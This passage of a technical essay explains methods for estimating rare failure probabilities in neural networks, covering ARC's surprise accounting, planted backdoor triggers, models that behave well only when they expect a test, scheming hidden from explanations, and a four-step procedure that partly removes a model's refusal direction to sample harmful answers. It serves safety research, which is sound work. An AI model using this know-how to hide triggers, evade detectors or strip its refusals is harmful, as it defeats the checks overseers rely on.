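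The example circuit passes this test. Its designer chose the top half at random, built the bottom half as its negation, and joined them with an OR. This fixed 23 yes-or-no choices that would have been left to chance in a random circuit: seven gate types, fifteen matches between NOT gates, and the final gate. Under this rule, a lookup table is also a good enough explanation if a network has memorised unrelated facts and no other explanation has a lower total.

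ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, applies the same rule to a network that nobody designed. The network takes two random numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest, which with two numbers is the smaller. It has 10 parameters and is wrong on about one pair in 13,000.

The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges. In each wedge, the difference between the network's two outputs has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with both coefficients positive, and the network's answer is right when this difference has the same sign as x₀ − x₁. In four wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the network is wrong only when x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal. This gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured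 rate.

ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the 10 parameters and whether each of four of them is larger or smaller than 1 in size;
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges;
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each.

The total is about 40 bits, and the explanation leaves almost no surprise. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible amount of optimisation to have gone into selecting the network, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

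This example is encouraging for rare events, because the calculation would work just as well for a much smaller error rate. If the coefficients agreed to one part in 2²⁷, the same formula would give about one error in 840 million. Estimating that rate by sampling would take billions of runs. The arithmetic would take no longer than before, though the explanation would grow from 40 bits to 72.

Checking the wedges one by one won't work for larger networks, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with depth. The checks would soon use more bits than the weights contain, and the optimisation that selected a network can't exceed the number of bits in its weights. Such a list of checks would therefore not count as a full understanding under this score. ARC believes it more or less fully understands a network with 32 parameters, but it has failed to do the same for one with 432.

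### Training an explanation

ARC sketches how the search might work for a large network:

1. Set up a generic explanation with free parameters. In the circuit, these would record whether each pair of NOT gates is the same or different. In a neural network, they might belong to a model of its activations, such as a variational autoencoder.
2. Adjust the parameters by gradient descent to minimise the total surprise, while the network itself is training.
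3. Use the finished explanation to check the properties of interest, such as how often the network fails.

Running the search alongside training is meant to capture how optimisation shaped the network, including any hidden trigger, because the finished weights might not reveal this. According to the Alignment Research Center, most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless, but an explanation built during training could record each piece of structure as it appeared.

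### The no-coincidence principle

If the total surprise stays well above the amount of optimisation, a developer might conclude that some structure remains undiscovered. This assumes that very unlikely patterns always have a reason, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle. The Alignment Research Center applies the principle to any behaviour that is extremely improbable according to a simple heuristic calculation, such as a network whose average output is many standard deviations from an estimate that works for random networks.

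Another of its examples is a reversible circuit, which rearranges the 2ᴺ possible N-bit strings without merging any. If a randomly built circuit behaves like a random rearrangement, it has a 1 in (2ᴺ)! chance of leaving every string unchanged. When N is 10, this is about 1 in 10²⁶⁴⁰, or 8,769 bits of surprise. Anyone who found such a circuit would look for a reason, and might discover that its second half undoes the first half gate by gate. According to the principle, every such circuit has some reason of this kind, whether or not anyone has found it.

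The principle needs a stronger, computational version to be useful for neural networks. This version is a conjecture that the reason for a phenomenon can always be written as an explanation not much longer than the phenomenon's description, in a formal language that an algorithm could use. Nobody has devised such a language. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, describes the conjecture as the cornerstone of ARC's agenda and finds it dubious but at least somewhat plausible. Christiano, now ARC's executive director, considers it very likely that computational phenomena have good explanations. The training loop also requires that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and he gives that less than even odds.

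Even if the conjecture is true, an explanation that leaves no surprise unexplained may still give the wrong tail estimate. The principle applies to behaviour that looks extremely improbable. A million runs without a failure are unsurprising if the failure probability p is very small, so they give no reason to look for a trigger.

### What the score does in the tail

Consider a network with 40-bit inputs, all equally likely, that fails on about 1,100 of the 2⁴⁰ possibilities, so its failure probability p is 10⁻⁹. Suppose two explanations differ only in the failure probability they imply, which is 10⁻⁹ for one and 10⁻¹² for the other. The correct explanation has an average advantage of 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ bits per input, the same as the divergence calculated earlier for activation models.

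| Inputs scored | Expected failures | Average advantage of the correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.009 bits |
| 117 million | 0.12 | 1 bit |
| 2⁴⁰ (all of them) | 1,100 | 9,400 bits |

With a million inputs, the correct explanation scores worse than the other if it is even 1 bit longer. It usually scores worse even when the two are equally long, because 99.9% of such samples contain no failure, and the explanation that implies a failure probability of 10⁻¹² then scores better by about 0.0014 bits. The correct explanation's small average advantage comes entirely from the one sample in a thousand that includes a failure.

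Scoring all the inputs would give a decisive answer, but requires the number that the developer is trying to estimate. If N inputs include k failures, and the explanation implies a failure probability of q for each, the remaining surprise is

k log₂(1/q) + (N − k) log₂(1/(1 − q)).

Anyone who can calculate this already knows k, and so already knows p, which is k/N. ARC could score its circuit on every input because there were only 256.

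The same problem arises if the explanation identifies the exact trigger. Suppose the network fails whenever 30 particular bits of its 40-bit input have particular values, which makes p about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Recording the 30 values takes 30 bits. On all 2⁴⁰ inputs, recording them would save about 32,000 bits compared with knowing only the failure rate. On a million inputs without a failure, it would save about 0.001 bits, so an explanation trained to minimise total surprise on such a sample would leave the trigger out.

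Jacob Hilton has suggested how a developer could use the score without knowing the answer in advance. Sampling might show, for example, that a network fails on fewer than one input in a million. The developer would look for the explanation of that fact with the lowest total surprise, then use it to calculate how likely a failure is. Hilton expects that the 23-bit explanation of the circuit would still be the best one for someone who knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs. That explanation implies that the circuit outputs TRUE on all inputs.

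A fairly small sample is enough to favor the full explanation in that example. After 54 different inputs, all with output TRUE, the OR-gate explanation totals 23.4 bits and the full explanation totals 23, the lowest of the four. The full explanation also implies the outputs for the remaining 202 inputs. This works because the same pattern determines the outputs inside and outside the sample. A trigger that plays no part in ordinary outputs would not show up in this way.

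Hilton's other suggestion has two stages. The developer first finds the best explanation for the network's average loss, which should reward a detailed account of its general behaviour. The developer then tunes this explanation with an objective that concentrates on the relevant part of the tail, much as developers fine-tune a language model after pretraining. The first stage could help if the same mechanisms produce both the failure and ordinary behaviour. For instance, an explanation of how a network recognises dates would help the developer estimate how often it concludes the year is 2032. But the second stage requires an objective that is sensitive to rare failures and needs no labels, and activation modelling also lacks such an objective. Hilton said that, for events too rare to sample, ARC was considering objectives other than surprise accounting.

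### The choice of what counts as random

The surprise of an explanation depends on its reference class, the set of alternatives it is compared with. In the circuit, noticing that the final gate is an OR adds 1 bit because ARC's reference class is random circuits in which AND and OR are equally common. If random circuits used four types of gate equally often, the final gate and each of the seven pairs would each add 2 bits, and the total for the full explanation would be 31 bits instead of 23.

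This makes little difference in the circuit, where the full explanation still scores better by a wide margin, but it could matter a great deal for rare events. When a sample of a million inputs favours the correct explanation by only 0.009 bits on average, a slight change in the reference class can reverse the ranking. ARC's researchers acknowledge that much of their surprise accounting is still ambiguous or informal. They also want to allow explanations that combine several reference classes or use subjective ones with no precise definition.

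Critics have also asked how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length, an established method that chooses the model giving the shortest combined description of the model and the data. Both count bits in a similar way, but surprise accounting has to explain why a particular circuit behaves as it does. Given 256 inputs and 256 TRUEs, minimum description length would discard ARC's circuit and choose one that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. This difference is essential for rare failures, because the simplest model of a million successful runs never fails, and only the real network's weights could contain evidence that the network can fail.

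### What an explanation should include

Explaining a large network also requires deciding what to explain. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identified finding specific enough explanations as a natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. Matolcsi later developed this worry in a series of critical posts, which ARC recommends to readers who want to understand the objections.

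A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" for a reason that lies in history, not in the network, so an explanation of the network has to accept this as a brute fact about the training data. But an explanation must not accept "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to" in the same way. The model might behave well only because it expects a test, and accepting its good behaviour as a brute fact would hide this.

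As Matolcsi describes it, ARC planned for the score to reflect how important each fact was to explain, instead of sorting facts into the two kinds. The search would use a limited amount of computing on whatever improved the score most. He calls this the problem of capacity allocation and doubts that anyone can define such a score. Suppose a model encodes the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the connection between them. A score that rewards shorter explanations would favor rediscovering gravity, which could take far more computing than training the model did. The search might then run out of computing before reaching anything related to deception.

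Defenders of the plan compare it with ordinary training. Gradient descent already determines which facts a network memorises and which it derives from others, without anyone specifying them, and they hope that a suitable score would lead the search to make the same choices. Matolcsi replies that training has an easier task, because a network has to learn only what improves its performance. The explanation must also include scheming, meaning a hidden plan to misbehave later, even though this may contribute nothing to performance and may not make the explanation simpler. It must do so without using capacity on all the other irrelevant details. The 30-bit trigger illustrates his point, because including it makes an explanation 30 bits longer and barely reduces the surprise that remains.

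### One explanation for many questions

In 2026 ARC gave Matolcsi a different answer. Christiano almost certainly wrote it, since its author mentions returning to ARC, and Christiano returned that year as executive director. According to the reply, the new plan doesn't seem to need capacity allocation for explaining the network's computation. The reply also describes a family of estimators, Gₘ(X | π), where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation and m is the available compute.

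If X is a random quantity, such as the average output of a random network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, π would also need about a trillion parameters, and it would have to let the estimator answer random questions about the network. π would then describe the structure that training put into the weights, rather than list a selection of important facts, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by computing for longer.

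An estimator can combine an explanation of a circuit's structure with direct computation. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but only the first 10 affect its output, and it happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation π records that the other 90 bits don't matter. It doesn't record the 49%, because there is no reason for that figure, so the estimator computes it by trying all 1,024 combinations. Random sampling would take about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49% from 50%.

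The reply also changes which facts the explanation may take for granted. ARC was once willing to accept some results of computation as brute facts, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything that follows from computation and to take only facts about the outside world from data. For example, an estimator should be able to work out how much a chess program's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen, more accurately than by playing out many games. An explanation can still treat "Obama" following "Barack" as a brute fact because it is simple, but it can't do the same with "this model always behaves well", because that is a fact about the model's whole computation and is about as complicated as the model.

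ARC again has to allocate capacity when it decides which facts about the data to include. The reply proposes learning every fact needed to predict the network's loss, on the grounds that this covers anything gradient descent could have taught the network. Matolcsi gives an example where this might not be enough for a rare event. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears twice in 10,000 prompts. Assuming independence gives a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹², but people who write one kind of prompt may also write the others, and the true figure could be as high as 2 × 10⁻⁴. The correlation depends on the people writing the prompts, so the model's weights don't necessarily contain it. According to Matolcsi, ARC's position is that an estimator needs only as much information about such correlations as the model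 has. That might be enough to catch a model that is deliberately waiting for a signal, but it wouldn't give the actual failure rate.

The reply adds that a question that takes n bits to specify may need another n bits of explanation. A question about how often the network fails after one particular 30-bit trigger might therefore need 30 extra bits of explanation, and only someone who already knew the trigger could ask it. The overall failure rate is easier to specify once the detector exists, but it is still a deliberately chosen question, and the new standard concerns accuracy on random questions.

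### The matching sampling principle

ARC states this standard as the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that an estimator with a suitable explanation can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computing. *Competing with sampling* begins with a simple version. For every network design there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights a short explanation π, such that for every error tolerance ε:

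- the estimator takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network;
- its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, the same as for sampling with that many runs;
- the estimator is mechanistic.

"Short" means that the size of π is at most proportional to the size of the weights. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but roughly means that the estimator uses deduction instead of the induction that sampling relies on. If the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, the estimator can't assume that it outputs 1 on the other inputs without an explanation of why it would.

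The Alignment Research Center points out that this version has a loophole, because π can simply state the network's average output. The estimator can copy the number and meet the error requirement without any understanding of the network. To close the loophole, ARC gives the network a second input, c, called the context. The estimator has to give the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and the error requirement becomes

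average over c of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance over x.

The same explanation must now be used for every context. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ contexts, and an explanation with a trillion parameters can't list an answer for each, so it has to contain something about how the network produces its outputs. The explanation only has to be accurate on average over contexts, because a context could itself be a program for the network to run. Accuracy in every context would then require estimating the output of any program without an explanation of that program.

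According to the principle, π exists, but a developer also has to find it. A stronger version adds an explaining algorithm that monitors the training and produces π in about the same time as training takes. This would roughly double the computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

### Squared error against compute

Before 2025, ARC was looking for good estimates but had no standard for when they were good enough. Sampling provides one, and researchers can check by experiment or proof whether an estimator meets it. *AlgZoo* still uses both surprise accounting, to judge whether ARC fully understands a network, and squared error for a given amount of computing, to judge whether an estimate is useful. For the 10-parameter network, a handful of operations gave the error rate as accurately as tens of thousands of runs. ARC now concentrates on squared error because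 it is easier to work with, more relevant to estimating low probabilities, and generally less demanding than full understanding. Even so, ARC would regard matching sampling on the 432-parameter network as a major breakthrough.

The Alignment Research Center's best guess is that explanations should be compressed descriptions of the network, so counting bits is still relevant. AlphaZero, for instance, learned to play games without human examples, so a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would in principle reproduce its weights. Running that program would take as long as training the network, so a practical explanation might also need longer programs that run faster.

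An estimator that always gives zero can still pass under the new measure. For an event with a small probability p, the variance of the output is about p, so the principle allows a squared error of ε²p. Estimating zero has a squared error of p², which is within the limit whenever p is below ε². With a budget of a million runs and p = 10⁻⁹, the limit is 10⁻¹⁵ and the squared error is only 10⁻¹⁸. The error requirement rules out this estimator only when the budget exceeds about 1/p runs, which is roughly when sampling would begin to find failures.

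Requiring the estimator to be mechanistic might exclude one that ignores the network, but it doesn't clearly exclude one that analyses the network and discards every rare contribution. ARC's hope for rare events therefore goes beyond the principle. ARC expects that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network would do far better on highly structured networks, as in the example where multiplying three measured frequencies replaced 10¹⁸ runs.

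## Testing a tail estimate when the truth is unknown

An estimator can satisfy every training constraint and still give a rare event the wrong probability. Developers can check for this only on problems where the true probability is known from another source. It isn't known in the most important case, a large trained network with an undiscovered trigger, so they have to test on substitutes. The substitutes with the most reliably known probabilities tend to be the least similar to that case.

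### Scoring an estimate

A test needs a score that responds to errors in ratio, such as the Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton adapted from 1960s work on speech transmission. With p for the true probability and q for the estimate, it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

Parulekar and Liu's shifted-power loss takes each probability t between the estimate and the truth, weights its distance from the truth by (t + ε)^−α, and integrates over t. The exponent α sets how much more the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate by the same factor. At α = 1.5 the two penalties are about equal, and α = 2 with no shift gives the Itakura–Saito loss. The small shift ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The table compares these scores for a true probability of 10⁻⁶, with α = 1.5 and the shift that Parulekar and Liu use for that α.

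| Estimate | Squared error | Itakura–Saito loss | Shifted-power loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10⁻¹² | infinite | about 1,065 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 | 3.0 |

As in the earlier comparison at 10⁻⁹, squared error penalises an answer of zero less than a tenfold overestimate, while the Itakura–Saito loss penalises it more. The shifted-power loss treats tenfold overestimates and underestimates alike, but its penalty for zero depends on ε. Dividing ε by 100 multiplies that penalty by about ten, so the developer should fix ε before seeing any results. Parulekar and Liu found that their ranking of methods stayed the same as ε varied over four orders of magnitude.

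Squared error in the logarithm also measures error by ratio, but unlike the Itakura–Saito and shifted-power losses it is not proper. Suppose half of a developer's networks fail with probability 10⁻⁴ and half with probability 10⁻⁸, and the estimator can't tell them apart. Predicting 10⁻⁶ for every network then minimises the expected loss, but underestimates the average failure probability by a factor of about 50.

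The rescaling step in Wu and Hilton's benchmark can hide a collapse to zero. It replaces each estimate x with axᶜ + b, where a, b and c are fitted constants. If an estimator always outputs zero, its rescaled estimates all equal b, and it scores about the same as the best constant estimate. The developer should therefore look at the raw estimates too.

### Networks with exact answers

The strictest test uses a network small enough to run on every possible input. If its inputs are strings of 30 bits, about a billion runs cover all of them and give p with no sampling error. They also give the exact failure rate among the inputs that start with any given string. The developer can then compare every intermediate estimate with its exact value and check whether small residuals go with small errors.

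Some networks with continuous inputs have exact answers too. ARC built by hand a version of its 10-parameter network, which picks the smaller of two random numbers, that never makes a mistake. This is already a useful test for false alarms, and a small change turns it into a test with an adjustable failure rate. Take the first hidden neuron's weight on itself, which is −1, and replace it with −(1 − δ). The network is now wrong when the first number x₀ is positive and the second lies between (1 − δ/2)x₀ and x₀. For small δ, these inputs form a wedge with an angle of δ/4 radians. Two independent Gaussian numbers are equally likely to point in any direction of the plane, so

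p ≈ (δ/4)/(2π) = δ/(8π).

Setting δ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ gives 10⁻⁹. The smaller change needs double precision, because single precision rounds the weight back to −1. An estimator that is accurate on the first network but not the second has a problem specific to rarer events.

Passing such tests is necessary but proves little about large networks. A learned estimator could work on ten-parameter networks by a method that fails at a thousand parameters. The failures here are also near-ties between two numbers, so the estimator doesn't have to discover a hidden condition.

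### Planted triggers

A developer can test whether an estimator detects hidden failure conditions by planting one. For example, a network can be given a trigger that makes it fail when 20, 25 or 30 chosen input bits have particular values. If the bits are random, the trigger occurs with probability about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ or 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, respectively. The same network without the trigger serves as a control. An estimator that gives the same estimate for both versions has not detected the trigger, even if its training loss is low.

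The known probability covers only the planted trigger. If the original network already fails on one input in 100 million, a trigger that fires on one in a billion raises the total failure rate by only 10%. One solution is to have the trigger cause an output that the rest of the network can't produce.

Hand-written trigger circuits may also be unrealistically tidy, and an estimator could learn to recognise them. Training the network to respond to the trigger avoids this but makes the true value of p less certain, because the network may also respond to near misses. If it also fails whenever exactly one of the 30 bits is wrong, there are 31 triggering patterns instead of one, and p rises to 2.9 × 10⁻⁸. The developer can measure this by grouping inputs by their number of wrong bits, sampling each group separately, and weighting its failure rate by how common those inputs are. This works well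 for near misses but would not reveal a one-in-a-billion failure among inputs with about 15 wrong bits, which are the most common.

In a harder version, the network fails only when the SHA-256 hash of its input has one chosen value. Nobody can find such an input, so an estimator that succeeds must work without one. But the "known" answer of 2⁻²⁵⁶ comes from treating the hash as random, so the test can't show whether that kind of assumption is safe in a trained network.

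The biggest difference between planted and natural triggers is that developers choose the planted ones, so an estimator could find every kind of trigger the developers thought of and still miss the kind that training produces.

### Events that a very large sample can count

Planting events is unnecessary when the event is rare but still frequent enough to count, as in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. To limit overfitting, they developed their methods on four of the eight input types and stopped changing them before trying the other four. The results were qualitatively the same on both halves.

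The measured probabilities used as answers are noisy for the rarest events. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should occur about four times in the 4.3 billion runs used to measure it, and Parulekar and Liu calculate that this gives the measured probability a relative standard error of about 48%. Even an estimator that gave exactly 10⁻⁹ would have an average Itakura–Saito loss of about 0.12 when scored against such measurements (leaving out counts of zero). The best methods in Wu and Hilton's comparison had average losses more than ten times as large, so most of their loss came from errors in their estimates rather than noise in the answers.

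Selecting events by their measured probability biases the measurements. A token needed at least five hits to reach the benchmark's lower limit of 10⁻⁹. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has about a 7% chance of getting that many, and if it does, its measured probability is more than twice the true one. A developer can avoid this bias by selecting events with one sample and measuring their probabilities with another.

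A much smaller sample can check the total probability of many rare events. Suppose an estimator gives a probability of 10⁻⁹ to each of 10,000 tokens. Only one token can rank highest on any input, so the probabilities add up to 10⁻⁵, and a million runs should produce one of these tokens about ten times. If it happens 1,000 times, the estimates are about 100 times too low in total. This check catches an estimator that is wrong by the same factor everywhere, even if its estimates are perfectly coherent. It doesn't show which estimates are wrong, because a few relatively common tokens could account for most of the hits.

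Results should also be broken down by rarity. Parulekar and Liu found that quadratic logit decomposition, which recombines two parts of a network's internal values, overestimates most for the rarest events. Wu and Hilton tuned their importance sampling methods on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, and think tuning on rarer tokens would probably have helped.

A trend across these bands can't guarantee accuracy at lower probabilities, because a different mechanism may produce most of the events there. Suppose a detector flags any output whose score exceeds a threshold. Ordinary variation pushes the score above a low threshold with probability 10⁻⁵ and above a high one with probability 10⁻¹², while a hidden trigger pushes it above both with probability 10⁻⁹. An estimator that misses the trigger underestimates the probability of a flag by about 0.01% at the low threshold and by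 a factor of about 1,000 at the high one.

### Averages over many networks

An estimator may be accurate on a single network by luck. ARC's 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time, so an estimator that always answers 95.3% would look perfect on it. ARC therefore suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, and averaging the estimator's squared error over many noisy versions. It considers averaging over networks trained from different random seeds better, but this takes more compute.

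Adding noise to a network can destroy the structure that made its failures rare. In ARC's trained 10-parameter network, errors are rare because two pairs of coefficients agree to within one part in 2,048. If noise makes them differ by about 1%, the same formula gives an error rate of about one in 630, some 20 times the original. An estimator could do well on the noisy networks even if it can't recognise the near-equality that training produced. Retraining from new seeds preserves whatever training reliably selects for, which is a good reason to do it despite the extra compute.

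A developer can measure an estimator's mean squared error across many networks without knowing the exact probability for any of them. The developer runs each network on two independent random inputs and records the results, y₁ and y₂, each 0 or 1. If the estimate is g and the true probability of a 1 is p, the product (g − y₁)(g − y₂) has an expected value of (g − p)², so its average over enough networks converges on the mean squared error. When the event is rare, though, both results are nearly always 0 and the product is g², so an estimator that always answers 0 has a measured error of 0 until both results are 1 for some network.

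ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest run with the platform AIcrowd, is the largest test of this averaging kind. Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of every neuron when the inputs are Gaussian. AIcrowd computes the reference answers by running each network on many sampled inputs. The score is the mean squared error in the final layer, multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used or by one half, whichever is larger. A program that goes over budget or crashes is scored as if it had output all zeros for that network. To discourage overfitting, AIcrowd will determine the prizes by running each team's chosen entry on new networks.

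| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Budget in arithmetic operations | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |

In both phases, the budget would pay for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network, counting one multiplication and one addition per weight.

The contest allows any method, including sampling, and the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. So far, this counts against ARC's strong expectation, stated in its announcement of the contest, that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling altogether. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, the participant skye_nygaard (2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference on 50 public networks. The method runs every network on the same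 fixed set of inputs, arranged so that averages over the set are exact for polynomials up to degree five. Published entries may not be typical. *A technique census of Phase 1* mentions a participant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 with better scores than their own, nearly all undocumented.

Phase 1 was a hard setting for ARC's approach because its cumulant methods already did worse than sampling at eight hidden layers. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give those methods a better chance. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

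Whoever wins, the contest tests estimates of ordinary averages in networks without selected structure. skye_nygaard reports a mean squared error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a typical error of about 5 × 10⁻⁴. That error is excellent for an average activation, but it is about 500,000 times larger than a probability of 10⁻⁹.

### Importance sampling as a check from below

The tests so far use substitutes for the network the developer cares about. Importance sampling tests that network itself, using inputs drawn from a different distribution on which failures are more common.

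Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed query. The randomness is in the model's answer, whereas in Wu and Hilton's benchmark it is in the input. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Record the model's internal values on harmful and harmless queries, and subtract the averages to find a direction associated with refusing.
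2. Partly remove that direction while the model writes, which makes it refuse less often.
3. Keep this unsafe version close to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities for each token, and by switching to the original after a certain number of tokens.
4. Choose the settings on a tenth of the queries, then sample from the unsafe version and weight the harmful answers.

They tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, and used another language model to judge the answers. Many failures appeared only with repeated sampling. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely token at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

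Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling for flattery and invented facts, and its advantage was largest where these were rarest.

These checks provide little evidence about probabilities far below 10⁻⁴. If a query's true probability of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁴, 10,000 samples contain one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out the queries with none. The average count among the rest would be 1.58, so the reference would be 58% too high on average. At 10⁻⁵, fewer than one query in ten would remain, each with a reference at least ten times too high. The paper reports an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one query and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for a rewording of it. Ordinary sampling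 broadly confirmed the high estimates for reworded queries, but it can't check the low ones.

A low estimate may only mean that the unsafe version of the model, which is sampled as a substitute, rarely produces the relevant failures. Suppose a model has two kinds of harmful answer. The first has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and makes up half of the unsafe version's answers. The second has a probability of 10⁻³, but the unsafe version produces it only once in a billion answers. With 500 samples, the estimate will almost certainly be close to 10⁻⁴, about a tenth of the true total, and the samples will agree well with one another. The method is still unbiased, because the second kind gets a weight of a million when it does appear.

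High estimates from importance sampling are more trustworthy than low ones. The estimate is never negative and its average is p, so it can exceed 10p at most 10% of the time. A single estimate of 10⁻⁵ therefore gives 90% confidence that p is at least 10⁻⁶. If a structural estimator gives 10⁻⁹ for the same network, its estimate is probably far too low. If importance sampling finds no instances of the event, the structural estimate could still be right.

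### What agreement between detectors reveals

Importance sampling also depends on the detector that decides which outputs count as failures. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judges can be wrong and that a capable misaligned model might evade them. Even without labels, comparing separate detectors on the same outputs gives some information about what they miss.

Suppose detectors J and K each catch 50 harmful outputs, with 25 in common. If they are independent, K catches the same share of J's 50 as it does of all the harmful outputs. That share is a half, so K's 50 catches imply 100 harmful outputs in total:

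50 × 50 / 25 = 100.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by catching animals twice and counting the repeats.

If another 60 harmful outputs are invisible to both detectors, the three counts don't change and the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 160. Each detector then catches 31% of the harmful outputs, and two independent detectors at that rate would share about 16 catches instead of 25. The excess overlap is evidence of a shared blind spot, but only someone who already knew the total could recognise it.

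False alarms instead raise the estimate. If each detector also flags 100 harmless outputs, with no overlap between the two sets, the formula gives 150 × 150 / 25 = 900. This is a serious problem for rare failures because harmless outputs greatly outnumber harmful ones.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) extended the idea to detectors that can make both kinds of mistake. If two detectors have error rates e₁ and e₂ and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate a then satisfies

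2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Three detectors give three such equations, which are enough to find their three error rates. If every pair agrees 82% of the time, each detector is wrong either 10% or 90% of the time, and assuming that they do better than chance selects 10%. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes how Platanios and his co-authors handled dependent errors by turning the problem into an optimisation over the agreement rates. Their method looks for the error rates that fit the agreement rates with the least dependence, which is again an assumption.

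Solving the three equations involves a square root, which *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) uses as a check that can reveal when the errors aren't independent. On a finite set of outputs, each true error rate is a ratio of whole numbers. An irrational square root therefore means the errors weren't exactly independent on that set, but a rational one doesn't prove that they were.

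An overall error rate is also the wrong measure for rare failures. Three detectors that never flag anything agree on every output, so the equations give them error rates of zero. If one output in a million is harmful, each of those estimates is too low by only one millionth, even though the detectors miss every harmful output.

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, address this with a different condition, that the detectors are independent once we know whether an output is harmful. Let h be a detector's catch rate and m its false-alarm rate. The covariance between the answers of detectors 1 and 2 is then

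p(1 − p)(h₁ − m₁)(h₂ − m₂).

Three detectors can give eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: p, three catch rates and three false-alarm rates. As long as every detector does better or worse than chance, the solution is unique, except that the meanings of "harmful" and "harmless" can be swapped.

*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) applies a similar condition to a single model. It assumes the model's input has three parts that are independent given the correct label, and the model's loss is built from separate terms for each part. Under these assumptions, the method can estimate the model's average loss on new data without labels, even if the data distribution has changed since training.

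All of these methods need examples of the rare event. If p is 10⁻⁹ and two detectors each independently catch half of the failures, both catch the same one about once in four billion outputs. A developer could apply the methods to harmful outputs found by importance sampling, but they can't reveal a failure that never appears in the sample. The independence condition is also hard to defend for detectors built from similar language models, which may miss the same subtle harms.

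Comparing tail estimators with each other also can't reveal an error they all share. If three estimators each estimate the probabilities of many events, and the random errors in the logarithms of their estimates are independent, then the variance of the difference between two estimators' logarithms is the sum of their error variances. If the three differences have variances of 2, 5 and 5, the error variances must be 1, 1 and 4, which identifies the least reliable estimator without labels. But if all three estimators are a thousand times too low on every event, that shared error cancels out of every difference.

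### Failures and the tests that catch them

| Failure | How it shows | Test that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse to zero | The estimator gives zero, or the same tiny number, with and without a trigger | Planted triggers, scored by ratio before any rescaling |
| Coherent but wrong by a constant factor | Residuals are near zero, but the ratio of estimate to truth is far from 1 and similar for every event | Exact answers, or one count pooled over many rare events |
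| Shared blind spots | Detectors or estimators agree, and nothing looks wrong | Planted failures of a kind that none of them was designed to find; agreement can't reveal them |
| Small residual with large error | Training loss is low, but intermediate estimates differ from the true fractions | Small networks with every input enumerated |
| Success at 10⁻⁵ that does not carry to 10⁻⁹ | Errors in ratio grow as events become rarer | Networks with an adjustable failure rate, and very large samples scored separately by rarity |
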